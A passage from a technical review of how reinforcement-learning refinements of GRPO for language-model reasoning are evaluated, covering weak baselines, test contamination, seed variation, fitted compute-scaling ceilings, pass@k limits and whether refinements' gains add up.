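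The GRPO scores in the table may also be low. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, GRPO's AIME 2024 score is 9.2%, while ISPO's is 32.2%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used plain PPO on the same base model, scored 19.7% when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it. Its training data differed, but its large lead over GRPO suggests that the copied GRPO score is far below the best a plain algorithm can reach.

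A poor prompt can also understate the starting score. Removing the prompt format raised the average score of Dr. GRPO's base model by almost 12 points. In the ISPO comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 50.6% on MATH-500, but it scored 64.3% in the standardized re-test. ISPO's final score of 83.6% is 33 points above the lower starting score and 19 above the higher one. The best format depends on the model, since instruction-trained models do worse without their usual chat format.

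### Unequal budgets

Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of giving the trained model many attempts at each problem and the base model only one or a few. The resulting gap can come from the extra attempts instead of a better policy. They recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, under the same sampling settings.

Even when two models get the same number of attempts per problem, the measured gain can depend on that number. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with its starting model on AIME 2024 and found a lead of 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. Training had made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but had barely increased the share of problems it could solve within ten. On AIME 2025, the lead was 4.4 points with one attempt and still 2.2 with ten.

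Training budgets are also difficult to compare, because methods that use equal computation can take different amounts of time. C3PO performs almost the same number of arithmetic operations as GRPO, but each step took 4.2 minutes instead of 2.7 because current software is slow at switching between several policies. Venkatkrishna and colleagues think better implementations could solve this. Until then, a developer with a fixed number of processor hours could run about 50% more steps with GRPO than with C3PO.

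A model's accuracy can also rise because it declines to answer less often. On a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 32B model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, but accuracy on the questions both attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so at least part of the improvement came from better answers.

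### Random rewards and familiar problems

The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen models improved on mathematics even when trained with random rewards. In the plain policy gradient, a random reward has no effect on average because, like a baseline, it does not depend on the answer. This holds exactly for the first update on a batch. In later updates, clipping can make the average effect nonzero, because it stops increases and decreases in probability under different conditions. Training could then push the policy in a consistent direction even though the reward carries no information.

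Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement from them must draw on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. A higher score on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a refinement makes better use of the reward. The refinement might only be more effective at bringing out existing habits or remembered answers.

There is evidence that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem's text and checked whether they could complete the text and give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0% of MATH-500 problems, and two larger Qwen models scored about the same. A Llama 3 model scored 2.8%. On AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, no model exceeded 3.3%.

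The MATH-500 result is striking because, with a fifth of the text removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only about 6 points below the 64.3% it got on full problems in the standardized re-test. The contrast with AIME 2025 is less informative, since the same model solves only 8.7% of those problems with the full text and would do badly on partial ones even without contamination. The Llama model may also be weaker at mathematics in general. To rule out a general ability to complete questions, Tu and colleagues ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, where the Qwen models had no consistent advantage. They consider a positive result a strong sign of overlap with the training data, but the test can miss problems that appeared there in different wording.

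When two algorithms are compared on the same model, contamination affects both, so it need not create a false lead. But the lead may only reflect better recall of memorized answers. Results on newer tests help to distinguish this from better reasoning. In the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the Dr. GRPO model improved on its starting model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.1 on AIME 2025. They take this pattern, which also appeared in other models, as a sign of overfitting to the older test. AIME 2025 is also harder for these models, so a weak model has less chance to show progress on it.

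Prior exposure to the test problems cannot explain all of the reported gains. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also started from a Qwen model, raised the score from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. The two gains are nearly equal, although the base model predates AIME 2025.

Evidence from newer tests is still limited for refinements of GRPO. The C3PO paper includes results on AIME 2026, which could not have been in the training data of either of its base models. C3PO led GRPO by 5.8 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two tied at 19.2% with Olmo 3. Each difference has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the two results are compatible with each other. With Olmo 3 on a recent set of programming problems, C3PO scored 15.2% and GRPO scored 13.8%.

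### Gains over GRPO with several seeds

Some papers from 2026 train GRPO and the new method several times each to account for variation between training runs, which repeated sampling from a trained model can't do. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did this for C3PO with three seeds on Olmo 3. C3PO beat GRPO on all three seeds. Its average gain over the six benchmarks was 0.89 points, slightly less than the 1.05 points in their main comparison. They report a p-value of 0.027 from a paired t-test. If the test was two-sided, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

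This p-value assumes that the gains from different seeds follow a normal distribution, and three gains are too few to check that. Without the assumption, a test can use only the signs and sizes of the three gains. If the methods were equally good, the new one would still win on all three seeds one time in eight. Three seeds can therefore support a claim that a gain is repeatable, but they give little information about its exact size unless it is large compared with the variation between runs.

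The case for VEPO is stronger. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed it in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add a bonus to GRPO's objective:

$$-\beta\sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so the bonus in practice makes every sampled right answer more likely and pulls hardest on the least likely ones. An ordinary entropy bonus would also encourage variety among wrong answers.

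The comparison with GRPO used two models already trained on R1's answers, with three paired seeds each and 32 sampled answers per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. The gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average gain is 2.2 points for both models. Assuming the gains are normally distributed, the 95% intervals are about 1.8 to 2.6 for the smaller model and 1.5 to 2.9 for the larger one.

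These gains vary surprisingly little across seeds. Each method's scores had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the differences between independent runs should have had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. The observed gains had standard deviations below 0.3. Runs that share a seed may see the problems in the same order, which could explain some of this consistency. Even ignoring the pairing, the average gains are at least five times their standard errors. Fu and colleagues claim only that the result is repeatable in the setting they tested.

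The VEPO paper also tested a version of the bonus that applied equally to all right answers, whatever their probability, with the same amount of tuning. This version beat GRPO by 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger, so more than half of VEPO's gain seems to depend on favouring unlikely right answers. Few papers in this literature separate the effect of a method's main idea from the effect of the stronger training signal that comes with it.

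The variation between these runs gives a rough way to judge other results. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points per run, chance alone would often produce a one-point gap between two methods trained once each, and sometimes a 1.4-point gap. With three unpaired runs per method, a gap would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. These figures apply to averages over six benchmarks with many answers per problem, and a single AIME score varies much more.

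Repeating a run with different seeds only tests whether the same recipe would do better again on the same model, data and benchmarks. It does not correct for the choice of those conditions, or for settings that developers picked because they worked well there. All of VEPO's evidence comes from Qwen models, and C3PO's repeated runs use a single model.

A different problem with Cue-GRPO is that the measure of success can decide the result. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) sort the right answers in a group into clusters by the methods they appear to use, such as substitution or splitting into cases. A program recognizes these methods from 27 types of textual cue. The new rule multiplies the advantage of each answer in a cluster of $c$ answers by $c^{-0.8}$, then rescales the multipliers so that their average is 1. Suppose seven right answers fall into clusters of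 four, two and one. GRPO gives the clusters 57%, 29% and 14% of the credit for right answers. The new rule gives them 38%, 33% and 29%, before some further safeguards are applied.

Cue-GRPO was tested with a Qwen and a Llama model on 90 AIME problems, with 256 answers to each problem and a single training seed by default. It beat a GRPO run with the same data and training steps, and its largest and most reliable gains came when the model had many attempts. The main summary score is the area under the pass@k curve from 1 to 256 attempts. Half of that area lies between 128 and 256 attempts, while pass@1 has a weight of 0.6%. A larger area is useful to someone who can check hundreds of answers and keep a correct one, but it is almost no evidence of a benefit to a user who asks once.

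## Faster learning against a higher ceiling

Most comparisons of refinements train each model for a set number of steps and compare the final scores, so the winner can depend on when the researchers stopped training. One recipe may lead because it learns faster, in which case the other would catch up with more training, or because it can reach a score that the other never will. Plotting each recipe's scores against compute can distinguish these cases, while comparing only final scores can't.

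### The saturating curve

Devvrit and colleagues fitted such curves in October 2025, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). For a given model and training set, they describe the score after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the recipe approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which training has achieved half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Well beyond the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling is roughly $(A-R_0)(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, so with $B=2$ each doubling of compute cuts the gap to a quarter.

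Suppose two recipes have the same ceiling, a total gain of 40 points, and $B=2$, but midpoints of 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe has gained 32 points and the slower one 20. After 16,000, they have gained 39.8 and 39.4 points. A comparison that ended at 2,000 GPU-hours would show a 12-point improvement, although the faster recipe only halves the compute needed to reach any given score.

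### What moved the ceiling

Devvrit and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from the Polaris collection, generating 16 answers to each of 48 problems per step. Every 100 steps, they measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They started from GRPO with DAPO's separate clipping limits and no KL penalty, then tested refinements one at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

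To learn how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance, they trained their final recipe three times. The estimates of $A$ varied by at most ±0.015, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore differ by 0.03, so a gap only slightly above 0.02 between two single runs is weak evidence that their recipes have different ceilings.

Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision gave the clearest gain, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduces the mismatch between the generation and training programs. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling by much more than the margin of error, and CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO.

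Part of DAPO's disadvantage may come from its settings. Its ceiling rose as the researchers widened the upper clipping limit, then fell once the limit was too wide, whereas CISPO did equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. They accept that a carefully tuned DAPO loss can reach a similar ceiling. GSPO needed clipping limits about ten times as wide as its developers had recommended, and some of its runs diverged for reasons the researchers could not find.

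Normalizing advantages by the group's spread, by the batch's spread or not at all gave similar curves, which agrees with the larger repeated test by Ge and colleagues. Averaging the loss by problem gave a higher ceiling than averaging by answer or by token. Leaving out groups whose answers all had the same reward also raised the ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems once the policy solved them in at least 90% of its attempts.

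Devvrit and colleagues still count averaging and problem selection among the changes that mainly affect speed. This fits their later tests, in which removing any one refinement from the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling. They are less consistent about PipelineRL. In the main text, they write that it reaches about the same ceiling as conventional training much faster, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that change the ceiling.

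The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines PipelineRL, CISPO, the 32-bit output layer, averaging by problem, batch-level normalization and both changes to problem selection, and it interrupts overlong answers. Its ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of recipes modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, MiniMax-M1 and Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit. The curve can't describe this kind of failure because it never declines.

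### Batch size, answer length and model size

The table gives the fitted parameters for larger versions of the ScaleRL run. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion parameters for each token.

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $B$ | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per batch, 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
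| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, slightly more than two identical runs might differ by. Each also more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling. If the standard run and the large-batch run both started at a score between 20% and 40%, their fitted curves would cross at roughly 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. A developer with a smaller budget would do better with the standard recipe, despite its lower ceiling. Scout's ceiling was 10 points above the smaller model's, and Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute.

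The number of answers per problem had no clear effect when the total batch size stayed the same. Groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 gave ceilings of 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead held the number of problems at 32, so larger groups also meant larger batches. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and levelled off early, while those trained with larger groups kept improving for longer. On the easier of two problem sets, the benefit of larger groups stopped at about 512 answers per problem.

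Their experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on two Qwen models and one Llama model, and sigmoid curves described the results. But they fitted the curves only to the points where a run set a new best score, so the fits don't show any later decline. Larger groups made success more reliable on the easier set, where the base model solved each problem 30% to 60% of the time, and helped the model find rare right answers on the harder set, where it solved each problem at most 6% of the time.

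### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

ScaleRL's longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but ScaleRL's processors were newer. Devvrit and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run stayed close to it. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

These predictions were easier than they look, because little improvement remained to predict. According to the fitted parameters, the smaller model had already made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours, and Scout had made 90% after 16,000. The long runs are therefore better evidence that the recipe stays stable than that one can find a ceiling early.

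The tests of single refinements relied more on extrapolation. With ScaleRL's parameters, a run would have made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 hours. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when scores rise quickly and irregularly, so each of these ceilings is estimated from only about 15 measurements. An increase from 0.52 to 0.61 is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error in the estimates, but smaller differences might not.

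The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gives a ceiling of 100%, or 74% if the fit starts at 5,000 hours. The sigmoid gives 64.5% in both cases, so Devvrit and colleagues prefer it.

Their curves also measure progress on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics and two models, although a run that trained on both mathematics and programming produced similar curves.

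In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curve on outside benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 350 steps and fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Over the remaining steps, which nearly doubled the compute, a run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

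Some of their fitted ceilings mean little. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the fit for the mathematics run gave a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The mixed run's ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that a run must be long enough to level off before its ceiling can be identified reliably. Most of their runs were too short, so they used the straight line. The fit in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* was steadier. Its ceiling fell by only 1.6% when the researchers removed the last 30% of the data, but they still treat such fits as a supplement to long runs.

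Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, found that reward followed a sigmoid curve in four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. About 70% to 80% of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. But they trained only a small set of added parameters and measured reward on the training problems, so the early plateau may not apply to full training.

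### Whether the base model limits the gain

The ceiling depends on the model as well as the training recipe, and some researchers think the model sets a limit that no refinement of this training can raise. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up or moved ahead when both had many. They concluded that training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

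A trained model can beat its base model at pass@1 but lose to it when both get many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Training has raised average pass@1 from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

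These losses also have a plausible mechanism. Training can reinforce a right answer only if the policy produces one, which seldom happens on the hardest problems, and updates from other problems can make these rare answers even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 120 AIME problems each model solved within a given number of attempts.

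| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base with some tokens from the trained model | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue, Chen and colleagues would predict, but this doesn't explain why its pass@1 stopped near 20%. A perfectly sharpened base model would solve on its first attempt every problem it can now solve in 256, which would give it a pass@1 of about 62%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because 256 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 23% of the time. The base model's range of solutions may eventually limit training, but this run ended far below that limit.

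In the experiment behind the last row, the base model wrote the answer but took the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 in the main test. The combination also beat the trained model by 6.1 points at 256 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was less certain. Combining the models can therefore keep much of the accuracy gain without the trained model's loss of variety, but it requires running both.

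Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, by sampling answers from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 across three models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. If training merely sharpens, it does so selectively, favouring the likely answers that are correct.

*ProRL*, the main early reply to Yue, Chen and colleagues, reported that a long training run on a mix of reasoning tasks produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. That claim is hard to prove by sampling, since the base model may still have a small probability of producing a strategy that is absent from a thousand of its answers.

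Cheng, Huang and colleagues found evidence for both sides. In mathematics, training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task of planning how to move boxes to their targets, training raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, even though the training problems were all mathematical. On one BoxNet problem, a Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 of 1,024 afterwards.

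A model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.29%, so training may have amplified a rare solution instead of creating a new one. The distinction matters little to users when the success rate rises from below 0.3% to 73%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, so a higher pass@k does not prove that the model has learned new strategies.

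*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a stricter result in a similar model of shared strategies: once strategies are specialized, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The proof assumes this specialization, and the loss on any one problem can be small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can extend the range of problems the model solves at large $k$.

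Chess allows closer study because a program can check each move. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly raised pass@16, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more.

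The quality of pretraining also predicted pass@1 after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Versions with longer pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. They compared scores at equal compute, so the results do not show that the ceilings differed. ScaleRL's fits suggest that the ceiling also depends on the base model, since moving to Scout raised it by 10 points, slightly more than the 9 points from the precision fix.

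## Whether gains add up when refinements are combined

A recipe usually contains several refinements, so their separate gains matter less than what they achieve together. Suppose a plain recipe scores 30, and each of two refinements raises the score to 38 on its own. If the gains were additive, a recipe with both would score 46. If it scores 40 instead, whichever refinement the developer adds second appears to be worth 2 points, although it would have been worth 8 if added first. With $S_0$ for the plain score, $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the scores with one refinement and $S_{AB}$ for the score with both, the size of this non-additivity is

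$$S_{AB}-S_A-S_B+S_0=40-38-38+30=-6.$$

A negative value means the refinements overlap. If each had reached only 32 alone and the pair still scored 40, the value would be +6, meaning each refinement works better when the other is present.

The estimated overlap is calculated from four scores, each with its own noise, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run. If scores vary by 0.5 points between runs, as they did in the repeated VEPO runs, a developer who trains each version once cannot reliably detect an overlap of less than about 2 points.

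The number of runs also grows quickly. Each refinement can be on or off, so testing every combination of $n$ refinements takes $2^n$ runs, which is 32 for five and 128 for seven. If refinements interacted only in pairs, 29 runs would be enough for seven, but the best-known published tables contain fewer than ten runs.

### Adding refinements in one order

*DAPO* starts from plain GRPO and adds one refinement at a time.

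| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level averaging | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

Each gain is the difference between two consecutive scores in the table, so the gains would add up to the total of 20 points in any order and however much the refinements overlapped. The table covers 6 of the 32 possible combinations of refinements and one of the 120 possible orders of adding them.

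The developers added dynamic sampling last, so its 8 points measure its gain on top of the other four refinements. They also tested it separately on a baseline setting, but that test measured speed, so it doesn't show how many points dynamic sampling would have gained if added first.

Overlong filtering and the length penalty both change how training treats answers that reach the length limit. The penalty gained its 3 points after filtering had already dealt with part of the problem. If the penalty had been added first, it might have gained more and filtering less.

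The size of DAPO's improvement also depends on its starting point. ByteDance's plain GRPO run scored 30%, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with its own version of GRPO, so the first 17 points of the improvement only matched DeepSeek's result. ByteDance's developers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important training details. If so, some of DAPO's refinements may make up for those details and could add much less to DeepSeek's full recipe.

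### Removing refinements one at a time

In *VAPO* (2025), Yue, Yuan and colleagues removed each of seven changes to PPO in turn from their full method. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO.

| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the critic before the policy | 11 | 49 |
| Separate values of $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 | 27 |
| Adjusting $\lambda$ to answer length | 45 | 15 |
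| Clip-higher | 46 | 14 |
| Token-level averaging | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation loss on right answers | 54 | 6 |
| Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of one | 55 | 5 |

The losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55. If the refinements' effects were additive, the losses would add up to exactly 55, and if the effects only overlapped, the total would be smaller. Some of the seven refinements must therefore depend on others.

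Without early critic training, the model's answers collapsed in length, as they did under plain PPO, and the other six changes together raised the score only from 5 to 11. A refinement that helps a model learn from long reasoning can do little if the model has stopped reasoning. Even without this row, the losses from removing each of the other six changes add up to 74. Excluding the second critic repair too reduces the sum to 47, so the evidence that the changes depend on each other comes mainly from the two critic repairs.

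Yue and colleagues describe the combined result as "better than the sum of the individual parts". The table shows that the parts depend on each other, but testing Yue and colleagues' claim would require a run with each part alone. Three runs of the full recipe peaked at 60 to 61, so even the 5-point losses are probably real if the other versions vary as little.

The two ByteDance tables also show different effects for the same refinements. Adding clip-higher raised DAPO's score by 2 points, but removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14. Token-level averaging added 1 point to DAPO and made a difference of 7 in VAPO. Both teams used the same base model, clipping limits and test procedure, and made 16 updates per batch, so the rest of the recipe probably explains much of the difference. One possible reason is that the DAPO team added clip-higher to an unfinished recipe when other problems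 still limited its score, while in VAPO, early loss of variety may have been the main remaining limit.

Removing one component at a time can't divide a gain into shares when one component depends on another. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains on rephrased versions of each problem and changes GRPO to pool the answers to all versions. The complete method raised pass@32 by 4.97 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Removing the changes to GRPO reduced the gain by 2.37 points, which the paper describes as roughly half of the total, leaving the other half to the rephrasings. But pooling does nothing without rephrasings, so removing those would eliminate the whole 4.97 points, and the two shares would add up to 7.34 points, more than the total gain.

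### Overlap in ScaleRL

Devvrit and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they returned the choices in their ScaleRL recipe to their earlier settings, one at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. One version removed the 32-bit output layer, another replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss, and a third replaced PipelineRL with conventional training. Others changed the averaging rule, the normalization, the treatment of groups without a signal, and the control of answer length. All the fitted ceilings agreed to within the 0.02 margin of error.

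Yet the 32-bit output layer and CISPO each raised the ceiling by a large margin when Devvrit and colleagues first added them. Across the tests, the ceiling was 0.52 with neither change and roughly 0.61 with both or with either one removed from the finished recipe. This resembles the invented example at the start, although the first tests were much shorter and used a different recipe.

The two changes may fix the same problem. ScaleRL's importance ratios include the numerical mismatch between the generation and training programs. The 32-bit layer reduces this mismatch, while CISPO keeps tokens that DAPO's loss would drop because of it. Using either change should therefore reduce the benefit of adding the other.

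Removing the seven choices one at a time does not show that all of them can be dropped together. A loss of just under 0.02 from each removal would fall within the margin of error, but seven such losses could add up to almost 0.14. Devvrit and colleagues also found a cumulative benefit in efficiency. To compare efficiency across versions, they gave every curve the same ceiling and refitted the exponent $B$, which was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both versions had the same midpoint, the version with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

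This difference is less certain than the large gains in the first tests. Devvrit and colleagues give no general margin of error for $B$. In their longest run, $B$ varied from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on which part of the data they fitted, a range a little more than half as large as the gap between the two losses.

A shared ceiling can also make refinements seem to overlap even when each has its full effect. For example, a recipe might have a total gain of 40 points, $B=2$ and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and each of two refinements might halve the midpoint. The table shows the points gained so far.

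| Compute used | Neither | One | Both | Sum of separate improvements | Joint improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 GPU-hours | 2.4 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 20.0 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 17.6 |

After 500 hours, the two refinements seem to depend on each other, and after 2,000 hours they seem to overlap. In both cases, together they cut the compute needed to reach any given score to a quarter, exactly as expected if each independently halves it. Curves of score against compute can show the difference between this and two refinements that fix the same problem, but a table of final scores cannot.

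The refinements also seem to reinforce one another on a third measure, stability. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Adding the precision fix let training continue to about 6,000 hours, and switching to CISPO extended it to about 7,000. The finished recipe ran for 16,000 hours without breaking down, and a version with larger batches ran for 100,000. A run fails at whichever weakness appears first, so fixing one weakness adds little training time if another would end the run soon after.

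### Simpler recipes

If refinements overlap, a recipe with only a few should do about as well as one with many. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba tested this in *Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison published at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Their recipe, Lite PPO, uses the ordinary PPO loss without a critic and adds two refinements: token-level averaging, and advantages that subtract the group mean and divide by the spread in the batch.

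Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. DAPO uses a different divisor from Lite PPO and adds clip-higher, dynamic sampling and special treatment of overlong answers, and the net effect of these differences was negative in these runs.

The evidence is training curves from one family of models, and the published settings list a single seed and 500 steps. Liu and colleagues also chose the two refinements because they had worked well in earlier tests on the same models, whereas DAPO's settings came from a different model four times the size of the larger one tested. Lite PPO's lead may therefore partly reflect a better fit to the models tested. Liu and colleagues attribute its success on the larger model partly to leaving out overlong filtering, but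 this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, about the limit in their standard settings.

The separate tests behind Lite PPO show how much a refinement's value depends on the model and the training conditions:

| Refinement | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Qwen3 models that had already had further training | Base models, where it sometimes lowered accuracy |
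| Token-level averaging | Base models | Further-trained models, where averaging by answer usually did better |
| Overlong filtering | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where it made little difference |
| No division by the spread | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |

Several of these results conflict with the ByteDance tables. DAPO and VAPO both gained from clip-higher on a base model, and DAPO gained 6 points from filtering at a limit of about 20,000 tokens. The number of updates per batch may explain the conflict over clip-higher. In the Alibaba runs on base models, the policy changed so little between updates that the clipping rate was only about 0.3%. With 16 updates per batch, more ratios move past the clipping limits, so raising the upper limit should have more effect.

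Liu and colleagues examined the answers that the filter ignores, which are those cut off at the length limit. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, many of these answers were repetitive or would not have ended, so ignoring them protected little useful reasoning. The lower limit cut off more answers that were still making progress. A model that rarely repeats itself or fails to finish could therefore benefit from the filter at a length where a weaker one does not.

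The starting model also limits how much refinements can add. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the further-trained Qwen3 models by only about 2%, so no combination of refinements could show a large gain. *Logics-STEM* (2026) compared the DAPO and GRPO losses on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024 (91.5% against 90.8%), but DAPO led by 2.1 points on AIME 2025 and by 3.3 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. DAPO's average lead over all six benchmarks was 0.9 points, compared with a 20-point gap between plain GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on a base model.

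### A long run with one refinement

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models using GRPO with no KL penalty and an upper clipping limit of 1.28. They treated this wider limit as part of the standard recipe. They kept the same settings for both models throughout training and used no curriculum, dynamic sampling or staged length limits. By their count, JustRL uses one of nine common kinds of refinement, while ProRL-V2, the successor to NVIDIA's ProRL, uses six and the Polaris recipe uses seven.

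JustRL started from a model trained on R1's answers and raised its average on nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2 reached 53.1% from the same model. Starting from a different model, JustRL scored 64.3% and QuestA, which uses partial solutions as hints, scored 63.8%. The second comparison is best read as a tie, and the first is also close.

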